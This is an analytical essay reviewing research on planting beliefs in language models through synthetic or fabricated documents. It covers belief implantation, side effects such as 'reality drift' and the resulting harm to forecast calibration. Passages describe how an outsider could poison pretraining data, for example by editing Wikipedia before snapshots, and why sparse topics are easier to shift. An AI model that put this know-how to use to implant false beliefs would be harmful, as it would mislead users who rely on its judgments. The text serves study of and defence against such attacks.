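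If the team divided the false text evenly, each comparison had about a million tokens, or one in every 100,000. That is close to the lowest amount at which implanted beliefs emerged in finetuning, but here the false text was far more diluted and the rest of the corpus could contradict it. The planted text also had an advantage that retrospectives would lack, because it directly answered questions very like those in the test, in the format of a chatbot conversation.

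An outsider could plausibly control this much text. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before its regular public copies are made. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the corpus they sampled from, so those edits alone could affect about 0.27% of the corpus.

### How far finetuning results carry over

Most of the evidence on implanted beliefs comes from finetuning, where false text is concentrated and comes at the end of training. Zhang and colleagues warn that learning from scratch may differ significantly from finetuning a trained model. Their models went through only about 5% of a full training run, so they too are an approximation of full pretraining.

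Narrow training can also do damage that has little to do with false beliefs. Late in the experiment by Churina and colleagues, one model gave Marseille as the capital of France and, when asked to explain, produced a request for advice on where to stay there. The 3-billion-parameter model's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 0.53 to between 0.37 and 0.41, averaged over each run. A copy trained only on true text lost about as much, 0.15 to 0.17 by its later stages, although the team attributes the damage to the false text.

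Dilution may protect a model less than the size of the corpus suggests, because the frequency formula depends only on the text that addresses the question. Suppose that existing text is evenly divided and a developer adds 1,000 retrospectives that all end in "yes". The credence rises from 50% to 50.5% if 100,000 genuine documents take a side, but to 95% if only 100 do. Beliefs about obscure contested questions would then be much easier to shift than beliefs about famous ones, even in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

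The documents that Tice and colleagues wrote about AI, however, had their largest effect when added at the end of pretraining. Finetuning results are therefore a better guide to the effect of retrospectives added during continued pretraining than to the effect of the same documents scattered through the original corpus.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers include harmless test cases at several rates in large pretraining runs and check which effects persist. Developers could do the same with retrospectives about minor questions due to be resolved within a year or two. Varying both the number of retrospectives and the amount of genuine text on each question would show which matters more.

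## Effects on beliefs the documents never mention

Most of the experiments so far tested models on the claims in their training text. But training on the Mars entries changes weights that the model also uses for questions about geography, medicine and fiction, so its answers on those subjects could change too. A developer who tested the model only on Mars would miss any such changes.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to expect fabricated documents to affect some beliefs they never mention. Finetuning models on narrow data, including synthetic documents about false facts, changed their activations even on the first few tokens of random text. Adding that change to a model's activations made it write text resembling the finetuning data. The training therefore affects how a model processes unrelated prompts, although this alone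 doesn't show that any belief has changed.

### Telling true statements from false ones

The forum post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used truth probes to look for changes in beliefs that the training documents never mention. It trained two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on three sets of synthetic documents. One set gave wrong baking instructions, such as putting frozen butter in cake batter. Another reported the discovery of a dwarf planet called MakeMake II, and the third claimed that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are.

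To build the probe, the researcher averaged a model's activations for true statements and subtracted the average for false ones. The resulting direction gives any new statement a score between 0 and 1. The training statements were about Spanish vocabulary, and in the original 8-billion-parameter model the probe classified other kinds of statement with 93.5% accuracy. The researcher then applied it to 40 simple statements, such as "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games", before and after training. These are the average scores for the larger model:

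| Training text | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False baking instructions | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| False dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| False mathematics | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Helpful assistant conversations | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Genuine mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

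Training on each false fact narrowed the gap the probe measured between true and false statements, and the gap remained narrower when the researcher refitted the probe after training. Training on the two sets of ordinary conversations did not narrow it. The researcher concludes that false facts in particular make truth harder to separate from falsehood.

The mathematics problems complicate this conclusion. They contained no planted falsehood, yet they narrowed the gap more than the baking documents did. The researcher suggests that the change of domain was responsible, but the false documents were also unlike ordinary conversation. The training sets also differed in size, with 40,000 items about baking, 60,000 about the planet and 80,000 about mathematics. In the larger model, the gap shrank more with each larger set, so the amount of training may explain some of the result, though the smaller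 model doesn't show this pattern. A better control would be synthetic documents in the same style about true facts, which the study didn't include.

In the larger model, scores for true statements fell, while those for false statements stayed near zero. In the smaller model, true statements still scored 0.92 or more, but scores for false ones rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18. If these scores reflect belief, the larger model became more skeptical and the smaller one more credulous.

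### How far a false fact spreads

The researcher also wrote 20 statements that each false fact would make more likely, along with their negations and 20 unrelated statements. For the dwarf planet, one consequence was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. An unrelated statement was that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. The average probe scores changed as follows:

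| False fact | Model | The fact itself | Consequences | Negated consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Baking | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Mathematics | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

Both models always gave the false fact more credence after training. The smaller model also gave more credence to the fact's consequences in all three runs, but the larger one did so only for mathematics. Scores for unrelated statements changed in the smaller model and stayed mostly the same in the larger one. A claim about Mars might therefore affect a larger model's other beliefs less, although both models are small by current standards.

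We shouldn't read these scores as precise credences. Before any training, the smaller model gave a score of 0.68 to the claim that mathematics varies by location. The scores for a claim and its negation also don't add up to 1, as probabilities must. In the larger model, the average score for the consequences plus the average for their negations totaled 0.87 to 0.98 before training and 0.80 to 0.88 afterwards. After training on the dwarf planet documents, both averages fell, which can't happen with consistent credences.

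*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) describes models trained on synthetic documents about the contested topics of factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the sentiment of the models' answers to directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related ones or their behaviour on practical tasks. Other models shifted politically after training on liberal or conservative conversations. This shift also faded as questions became less related to the training subjects, but it did affect a practical task that tested for gender bias.

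This need not conflict with the finding by Slocum and colleagues that models used implanted claims in practical tasks, because those tasks depended on the claim itself. One example is writing code for an oven that has to bake a cake.

Training on conversations can also have much wider effects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on factually defensible answers to economics questions that leaned either left or right. The model's views moved in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Putting a few of the same examples in the prompt shifted its views the same way, but training shifted them further, in some cases to endorsing political violence.

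The format may explain the difference, because a conversation trains the assistant's own answers, whereas an encyclopedia entry is someone else's text. If so, a library of Mars retrospectives would change what a model says about Mars more than its views on whether governments should pay for space travel. However, the ICML study used different subjects for its documents and its conversations, so the content may also have mattered.

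### Whether extreme beliefs move most

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that belief scores near 0 or 1 moved more than scores near 0.5. Among the consequences of the false facts, statements with low initial scores rose the most, with an average rank correlation of −0.67 between the initial score and the change. Among the negations, statements with high initial scores fell the most, with a correlation of −0.39. If this held generally, beliefs about contested questions would change relatively little, because a model's scores on them should start near 0.5.

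A reader who treated the documents as evidence would show a different pattern, with credences near 50% moving more than those near 0% or 100%. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a credence of 50% to 75%, but it raises 5% only to 14% and 95% only to 98%.

The trend could also come from regression to the mean. A statement's probe score depends partly on its wording. One with an unusually low score probably has wording that happened to lower it, and after training changes the activations, that quirk is likely to be weaker. The score then rises even if the model hasn't changed its mind. If scores are equally spread out before and after training, and the two sets have a correlation of r, then:

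correlation between initial score and change = −√((1 − r) / 2)

With r at 0.7, this gives −0.39, the figure for the negations. To get the −0.67 for the consequences, r would have to be about 0.1, meaning that training had almost scrambled the order of the statements. Regression to the mean alone could explain the weaker trend for the negations, but probably not the stronger one for the consequences.

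The study's best evidence against regression to the mean is that unrelated statements, scored with the same probe, showed no systematic trend. This rules out noise that affects all statements equally. But documents about baking probably disturb the scores of sentences about baking more than those of sentences about sloths, and larger disturbances produce more regression to the mean.

Low scores might also rise most simply because they have the furthest to go, if the documents push every consequence towards the same high score. But extreme scores did not always move much. In the larger model, the plainly false statements started at 0.02 and rose by at most 0.02.

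A fairer test would score two wordings of each statement before training, using one to decide which beliefs are extreme and the other to measure the change. This study is weak evidence that contested questions are safer than settled ones.

### Treating invented things as real

In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found that models became more likely to treat unrelated invented things as real after training on synthetic documents. They call this side effect reality drift.

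The team trained Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B on documents about PRISM-4, an AI system from an invented company called Nexus Research. There were four sets of about 40,000 documents, and each set gave PRISM-4 a different habit, such as promoting itself. Much of the material is mundane, such as a letter from the company about a disputed bill of $12,750.

The team then asked the models whether various things were real. In one version, they used the prompt "Is Tyrell Corporation real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. Ordinary SDF raised Qwen's probability that the Tyrell Corporation, the android maker in *Blade Runner*, was real from 3% to 53%. For Harry Potter, the probability rose from 1% to 55%.

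These were not isolated cases. The team tested 50 real things, 49 from well-known fiction and 47 with made-up names, such as Orrenhaus Labs. They measured how well the models kept the groups apart:

separation = average P(real) for real things − average P(real) for unreal things

Reality drift is the loss of separation between real things and made-up or fictional ones. In Qwen, the separation between real things and made-up names fell from 87 points to 31, and that between real things and known fiction from 85 to 39.

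The 55% for Harry Potter probably exaggerates what a user would see. With most question wordings, the original models gave very little probability to either "real" or "fictional", so the comparison was between two unlikely words. Nutter and colleagues therefore let the models answer freely and had another model judge the replies, leaving out unclear ones. By this measure, the trained Qwen model treated known fiction as real 30% of the time, compared with 53% using word probabilities for the same sample of names. For made-up names, the two measures were close, at 58% and 60%.

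The gap between the two measures was even larger in OLMo 3 32B. After training, its word probabilities gave known fiction a 40% chance of being real, but it called fictional things real in only 2% of judged replies, the same as before training. The evidence that models start to accept unfamiliar names as real is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they start to treat well-known fiction, such as Harry Potter, as real.

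Truth probes also separated true from false less clearly in the trained models, but here the main reason was that scores for true items fell. In Qwen, the average score for real things fell from 76% to 60%, while the average for made-up names rose only from 45% to 50%. In the forum study, the larger model's scores for true statements also fell. Researchers can therefore agree that a model has become worse at telling real from unreal but disagree about whether it has become gullible or doubtful.

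Sutradhar and Roger checked for reality drift with their own documents and a smaller model. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a different false claim. They compared invented things with real ones of the same type, such as the invented mineral orrenite with real olivine. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average separation between real and invented things fell from 0.938 to 0.620. Nearly all the loss came from invented things, whose average estimated chance of being real rose from 1% to 34%. The estimate for real things stayed at about 95%.

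Separation fell much less for known fiction, from 0.992 to 0.925. Dies and colleagues also found that familiar fiction disturbed models' beliefs less than made-up names did. With the prompt-conditioned version of SDF, which puts each claim in a tag, separation for invented things stayed at 0.842. This is a useful replication with different documents, but Sutradhar and Roger used Nutter and colleagues' word-probability method, so both sets of results share its weaknesses.

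The size of the drift depends on the training documents. When Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on false facts, such as an eruption of Vesuvius in 2015, the average probability it assigned to made-up names rose from 6% to 19%, compared with 59% after training on the PRISM-4 documents. The false-fact runs used fewer synthetic documents and mixed in web text and conversations. They also mostly made claims about real people and places, whereas the PRISM-4 documents constantly referred to an invented company. Retrospectives about invented laboratories and discoverers might have an effect closer to that of the PRISM-4 documents.

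The largest model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters), drifted much less. The average chance it gave made-up names of being real rose from 6% to 15%, and the chance it gave known fiction rose only from 1% to 2%. But the documents also had less of their intended effect on this model. It gave Nexus Research and PRISM-4 a 73% chance of being real, compared with about 95% in the smaller models, so gentler training may explain part of the difference.

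### Learning from the documents before post-training

Nutter and colleagues suspect that ordinary SDF causes drift by interfering with what the model learned in post-training. They therefore tried a method called grafting. They trained the base model, which had not yet gone through post-training, on the synthetic documents and recorded how its weights changed. They then added that change to the finished assistant:

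grafted model = post-trained model + (base model after the documents − base model)

The assistant gets the effect of the documents without training on them directly. The following are averages over the four sets of PRISM-4 documents, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Qwen: original | Qwen: SDF | Qwen: graft | Llama: original | Llama: SDF | Llama: graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Nexus Research and PRISM-4 are real | 25 | 95 | 98 | 39 | 95 | 98 |
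| Separation from made-up names | 87 | 31 | 70 | 78 | 23 | 66 |
| Separation from known fiction | 85 | 39 | 63 | 87 | 50 | 81 |
| Strength of preferences | 65 | 33 | 45 | 85 | 42 | 73 |
| Behaviour matching the documents | 25 | 61 | 54 | 27 | 75 | 43 |

Grafting implanted the belief as firmly as ordinary SDF. Ordinary SDF also reduced the models' separation from made-up names, and grafting avoided 68% of that loss in Qwen and 78% in Llama. Some drift remained, and Qwen still gave Harry Potter a 25% chance of being real. The grafted models also kept clearer preferences when choosing between two items from a list of 500.

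The main drawback of grafting was that the grafted Llama model was much less likely than the ordinary SDF model to act as the documents described. Grafting may therefore do less damage simply because it has less effect.

The team also compared the methods at similar levels of belief. They used ordinary SDF models from partway through training on the false facts, when their answers to open questions favoured the claims about as often as the grafted models' did. Grafting still caused less drift, with a separation from made-up names of 81 points in the grafted models and 60 in the ordinary SDF models.

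Tests on OLMo 3 support the idea that the stage of training matters. The team trained the model on the PRISM-4 documents at several points in its development and added each weight change to the final assistant. The change learned before post-training left the separation at 70 points, close to the original 72. Changes learned at later stages reduced it to between 42 and 49.

Grafting avoided the damage, but it hardly implanted the belief in this model. When OLMo answered freely, none of the judged replies treated Nexus Research or PRISM-4 as real, compared with 90% after ordinary SDF.

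A developer would probably add retrospectives to pretraining or mid-training, before post-training. Nutter and colleagues tested this order too. They continued pretraining Qwen3-14B's base model on one set of PRISM-4 documents, mixed with an equal amount of educational web text, and then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. For comparison, they prepared a control model the same way but with only web text, and used it to test ordinary SDF and grafting.

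All three models exposed to the documents gave Nexus Research and PRISM-4 a 94% to 95% chance of being real. But the mid-trained model rated other made-up names only 5 points higher than the control did, and its average for them was far below the 61% after ordinary SDF and the 50% after grafting. Grafting avoided only about a third of the drift in this setup, so it still overstated the side effects of real mid-training. The differences were larger on a test of school mathematics, where the mid-trained model scored 92%, the control 82%, the grafted model 65% and the ordinary SDF model 3%.

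The mid-trained model believed in the invented company as firmly as the other models did, but its other beliefs were nearly intact. This is only partly reassuring, because a developer who looked only for general damage could conclude that the fabricated retrospectives had done no harm.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training order, because the mid-trained model's documents came with ordinary web text and the SDF model's did not. The post-training was also small by commercial standards. Even the control assigned a 53% probability to the invented company and its AI system being real, so it was already worse than the official Qwen model at judging what exists.

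Later training can also weaken the implanted belief. In another experiment, the team trained Qwen models that had already gone through ordinary SDF on conversations in which the assistant mostly denied having any unusual habits. The average probability the models gave to made-up names being real fell from 60% to 12%, but their belief in Nexus Research and PRISM-4 also fell, from 94% to 34%, and their belief in real things fell from 92% to 68%. The models had become more sceptical of everything rather than better at recognising what was invented.

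### The effect of a document tag

A simpler way to reduce drift is to start every synthetic document with a masked tag, as Slocum and colleagues did. Nutter and colleagues found that this helped protect other beliefs. With ordinary SDF, the tag reduced the average probability Qwen gave to made-up names from 59% to 28%, and to known fiction from 52% to 26%. Before training, the figures were 6% and 8%, so the tag removed about three-fifths of the drift. Combining the tag with grafting lowered the figures to 10% and 16%.

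The tag hardly affected belief in Nexus Research and PRISM-4: belief averaged 92% with the tag and 95% without it. But the tag took 13 points off the score for how often the model behaved as the documents described.

The side effects remained latent in the tagged models' weights and returned when the team multiplied the weight changes by 1.5. The average probability the models gave to made-up names being real rose to 70%, higher than without the tag. A developer who tags retrospectives and then strengthens the training to compensate could therefore lose the tag's benefit.

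Tagging the Mars entries might help keep a model from believing in other invented laboratories, but it probably wouldn't stop the model from believing in the three that the entries describe.

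## What the shifts do to calibration

A change in belief harms calibration if the new probabilities fit the outcomes worse than the old ones did. No experiment has measured this for fabricated retrospectives, so the best way to judge the harm is to work through an example.

### Twenty questions settled as "yes"

Suppose a model gives each of twenty open claims a probability of 50%, and ten turn out to be true. Its Brier score is 0.25. A developer then trains it on retrospectives that describe all twenty as true, and its credence in each rises to 95%. Each true claim now contributes 0.05² = 0.0025 and each false one 0.95² = 0.9025, so the average score worsens to 0.4525. The entire increase of 0.2025 is calibration error, equal to (0.95 − 0.50)².

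The result depends on how many of the claims prove true:

| Claims that prove true | Brier score at 50% | Brier score at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.4525 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.3625 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.2275 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

If all twenty proved true, the model would look like a superb forecaster, but only because whoever wrote the retrospectives was lucky or well informed. The model would have moved towards "no" if the writer had chosen that ending.

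Even if an author's endings are right 60% of the time, they justify a credence of only 60%. If twelve claims proved true, that credence would score 0.24 and the model would score 0.3625.

The model at 95% does better than the model at 50% only if at least fifteen of the twenty claims turn out to be true. If the claims are independent and each has an even chance, this happens about 2% of the time. But claims about one subject are rarely independent. If all twenty depend on whether the same Martian rock cores contain fossils, they could nearly all come out the same way, and the misled model would have about an even chance of a near-perfect score. A fair test would need claims that don't depend on the same finding.

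A study of this effect would need a control model, because few assistants start out well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than base models, and attributed the difference to post-training. Without a control that had the same post-training but no fabricated retrospectives, a researcher could mistake this overconfidence for an effect of the documents.

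### How an average hides the error

The usual measure of calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a researcher tests the model on the twenty questions and on 100 others where its confidence exactly matches its accuracy. The error on the twenty is 45 points, but they make up only a sixth of the test, so the pooled error is 7.5 points. That figure might not attract attention, since *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) reports an error of 11 points in Portuguese, before any correction, for one model that sorts short requests by purpose.

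Overconfidence about open questions can disappear from a pooled calibration score. Suppose the model gives 95% to twenty answers to open questions, ten of which are true, and to 180 easy claims, all of which are true. Then 190 of the 200 claims are true, or 95%, so the pooled calibration error is zero even though the model is 45 points too confident about the open questions.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found real errors that cancelled in this way. They trained a predictor to estimate whether answers from Qwen3-8B were correct and calibrated it separately on each topic. Among computer security answers that the predictor rated 70% to 80% likely to be right, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But only 50% of these answers were right when the model's written reasoning covered several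 plausible options, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Each group contained only a few dozen answers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Why one correction for every topic fails

Developers can adjust a model's confidence after training. In temperature scaling, they choose one number, T, and divide every log-odds by it:

new log-odds = old log-odds / T

The log-odds of 50% is 0 and that of 95% is about 2.9. A large T pulls every probability towards 50%, so it lowers a justified 95% as much as an unsupported one.

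Suppose the model gives 95% to the twenty settled questions, of which ten prove true, and also to twenty sound claims, of which nineteen do. Altogether, 29 of the 40 are true, or 72.5%. These are the Brier scores with no correction, with one correction that lowers all forty to 72.5%, and with a separate correction for each set:

| Correction | Settled questions | Sound claims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
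| None | 0.453 | 0.048 | 0.250 |
| 72.5% for all | 0.301 | 0.098 | 0.199 |
| 50% and 95% | 0.250 | 0.048 | 0.149 |

The single correction improves the average and makes the pooled calibration perfect. But the model is still 22.5 points too confident about the settled questions and is now 22.5 points too cautious about the sound claims.

Another common method, Platt scaling, can also shift every log-odds by the same amount. A shift large enough to bring the twenty questions from 95% back to 50% would lower a justified 50% to 5%. It would also fail if a user asked the opposite question, because the model's error favours whatever answer the documents gave, which isn't always "yes". A model that gives 95% to past life on Mars, if consistent, gives 5% to the claim that Mars was always lifeless. That 5% should rise to 50%, but the same shift would lower it to about 0.3%.

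Platt scaling can't reorder cases, as Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) point out in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*. If the model gives the Mars claim 95% and a well-supported claim 80%, the Mars claim will still have the higher probability after rescaling.

Experiments on ordinary errors show the same limits. Brom and Weigang used temperature scaling to cut their model's overall calibration error in Portuguese from 11 points to 4.5, but its error on requests about dates and times was still 31.2 points. Part of that gap is an artefact of the measure, which tends to exaggerate error in small groups. On four question-answering tests, Fedorova and colleagues found that correcting each topic separately gave Brier scores 7% to 23% lower than one correction for all topics. Adding features of the model's reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, lowered them by a further 4.5% to 15%.

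Those features might not help with retrospectives. A model that has learned the Mars entry as background knowledge may show no hesitation, and Slocum and colleagues found that implanted beliefs usually persisted through extended reasoning.

A more basic problem with correcting by topic is that it requires questions from the topic with known answers, and open questions have none. A developer could use a correction fitted to questions that have already resolved, but corrections don't always transfer. Brom and Weigang used English data to set a confidence threshold meant to guarantee 95% accuracy among the answers a model accepted. The threshold reliably met that target in only 8 of 51 other language settings.

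Metaculus' *FutureEval*, a forecasting benchmark, reports that most winning bots already use global corrections. They combine several forecasts, adjust their calibration afterwards and cap extreme predictions. Capping predictions at 90% would improve the misled model's score on the twenty questions only from 0.4525 to 0.41. Combining forecasts would help little if they all came from models trained on the same retrospectives.

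### Three failures and what the experiments measured

Training on retrospectives could damage a model's probabilities in three ways, and the evidence for each is different.

A model could change its credence after training on a document that carries no evidence, to which a careful reader would assign a likelihood ratio of 1. Experiments on implanted facts show that models do this, but mostly with claims already known to be false. Nobody has measured how many points a model's credence moves on a contested question.

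A model could also become unable to hold a claim near 50%, even without an overall lean towards "yes". Suppose the retrospectives report ten questions as resolved "yes" and ten as resolved "no", with the answers chosen by coin toss. The model then assigns 95% to the first set and 5% to the second, and half the claims in each set prove true. Its average credence is 50%, which matches the share of true claims, but its Brier score is again 0.4525.

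The evidence on how these shifts affect calibration is indirect and mixed. Churina and colleagues' models changed their answers without becoming more ambiguous, while Pham and colleagues' models became less certain. Neither experiment tested whether a model could still give a contested claim an intermediate probability when it should.

The third possible failure, losing the ability to tell real things from invented ones, is the best measured. Researchers recorded the models' probabilities before and after training, and the right answers were known, so we can estimate the Brier score. After ordinary synthetic document finetuning, the models that Sutradhar and Roger tested gave invented things an average 34% chance of being real, up from 1%. If the models gave every invented thing the same probability, the Brier score would be 0.34², or about 0.12. If they were certain that 34% of the things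 were real and that the rest weren't, it would be 0.34. The true score must be between these two. Before training, it was at most about 0.01.

That is a large loss, but this reality drift is a poor measure of the harm on contested questions. Nutter and colleagues found that a model can firmly believe an implanted claim with little drift.

### Training a model to be calibrated

Two methods from 2026 train calibration directly, but neither paper tested its method on a model that had learned from misleading text.

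The closer of the two to the problem of retrospectives is SuffiCE, which Li, Shung and Stadie introduced in October. It trains a model to judge, before answering, whether the evidence in its prompt is enough for a correct answer. The method has three steps:

1. The researchers give the model the same question with different pieces of evidence, such as a patient's history with or without a biopsy.
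2. The model answers ten times from each set of evidence, and the share of correct answers becomes the target. If seven are right, the target is 70%.
3. The model chooses between answering now and seeking more information. Training adjusts the probability it gives to answering now until this matches the target.

The training loss for a confidence c and a success rate s is:

loss = −s × log(c) − (1 − s) × log(1 − c)

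This is lowest when c = s, so the model gains nothing by overstating its confidence.

The team tested four models on two sets of medical cases and on questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. SuffiCE lowered the Brier score by 20% to 60% compared with the untrained models, and by 5% to 28% compared with Platt scaling. The team calculated these scores from the model's confidence and its success rate over ten answers, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.25 in the twenty-question example.

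SuffiCE also taught the models to distinguish decisive evidence from evidence that merely adds detail. Some of the Wikipedia questions took three paragraphs to answer. With only the first two, the untrained model was 71% confident but right only 6% of the time. After training, its confidence fell to 16%. In one medical case, a newborn had a bowel obstruction that only a biopsy could explain. The untrained model was at least 96% confident whatever evidence it had, while the trained one stayed near 50% until it had the biopsy result.

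A model with this skill might detect that the 2041 entry contains no evidence for its ending. But SuffiCE taught the skill with documents in the prompt, and the irrelevant paragraphs in its experiment weren't false. SuffiCE also counts what the model already knows as evidence, so a model that has learned the contents of the Mars retrospectives may judge that it has enough evidence to answer without any documents.

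If the absorbed claim were known to be false, SuffiCE could correct this, because the model's sampled answers would be wrong and the target would fall. An open question has no correct answer to grade against, so the developer would have to hope that caution learned on other questions carried over.

The other method, calibration finetuning, concerns a different kind of calibration. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked models to produce random numbers from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean. Language models are bad at this and tend to repeat a few numbers. The team trained the model on the exact probability of each possible next token in one version of the method, and on numbers drawn from the distribution in the other.

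The experiments covered twelve models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Both versions typically reduced the error by a factor of two to four on types of distribution the models hadn't trained on. The models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city, but many got worse at school mathematics.

Baldelli and colleagues say they are not studying calibration of a model's uncertainty about facts. A model that had learned to sample perfectly and gave the Mars claim 95% credence would say "yes" in 95% of its answers. Its answers would reflect its credence more accurately, but the credence would still be wrong.

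Their second version is still relevant to retrospectives because the models learned the intended frequencies from examples alone. Like the earlier coin-flip experiment, this result fits the idea that a model might count the endings of retrospectives as outcomes. However, the prompts in the experiment named the distribution, while nothing in a set of retrospectives indicates that the endings are meant to represent one.

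### What poor calibration would cost forecasters

These errors matter more now that language models are among the best forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

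The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on another benchmark. But the institute last collected forecasts from its top human forecasters in 2024, so it has to extrapolate how they would do now.

People can therefore get expert-level forecasts on almost any question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that hiring a team of top human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A planetary scientist might never hire such a team but could ask a model where on Mars to look for fossils. If retrospectives had raised the model's credence from 50% to 95%, the scientist would have little reason to suspect this, given the model's record on other questions.

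A good overall record can hide poor forecasts on one topic, even without fabricated documents. Alexander reports that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. AI did solve one, so that forecast contributes 0.9025 to a Brier score, as much as each false claim to which the misled model gave 95%.

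Forecasting tournaments would probably miss an error about the 2030s, because organisers can only score questions that have resolved. Bots also search for recent information, which could correct some of the error on questions in the news but would help less on questions that nobody has written about lately.

### Questions that never resolve

Some questions, such as whether an AI system is a moral person, will never produce an outcome to score. Calibration tests often leave out such material. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), for instance, doesn't cover subjective advice or claims whose truth changes over time.

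One proposed solution is to score forecasters against each other. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), forecasters give their probabilities in turn until the process stops at random. Most of them earn more the closer their forecast is to the last one. The paper proves that honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest and the last forecaster has enough independent information.

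Models trained on the same retrospectives would violate that last condition. They would agree with each other at 95% and earn high scores for it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) raises a related objection to ordinary prediction markets that settle at their own final price. The review argues that such a market is a bubble with no underlying value and that there is no good reason to expect it to work.

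Simulations offer a better standard for some questions. Nobody can rerun an election to find out how the losing party would have managed the economy. Alexander describes a project at the Forecasting Research Institute that uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. They can then compare a model's forecast with the spread of results. This works for questions about cause and effect, but not for moral questions, such as whether a character in the game has rights.

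Fabricated retrospectives allow a simpler test, because a document without evidence or argument should leave the model's credence unchanged. A researcher can therefore measure the error by comparing the model with a copy that had the same training without the retrospectives. If the copy's credence is well calibrated, the expected harm to the Brier score is:

expected increase = (credence with retrospectives − credence without)²

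A rise from 50% to 95% gives 0.2025, as in the twenty-question example, and the researcher can calculate this before any of the questions resolve.

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, shows that rewording a prompt can move probability between phrases that mean the same thing. In his example, "urgent review" falls from 45% to 20% while "immediate escalation" rises from 15% to 40%. The total for an urgent case stays at 60%, so a researcher who tracked only one phrase would wrongly record a change in belief.

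A moral question has no outcome, so the squared difference no longer predicts a Brier score. It still measures how far the model's belief moved without a reason, as long as the documents state a verdict and give no arguments for it.
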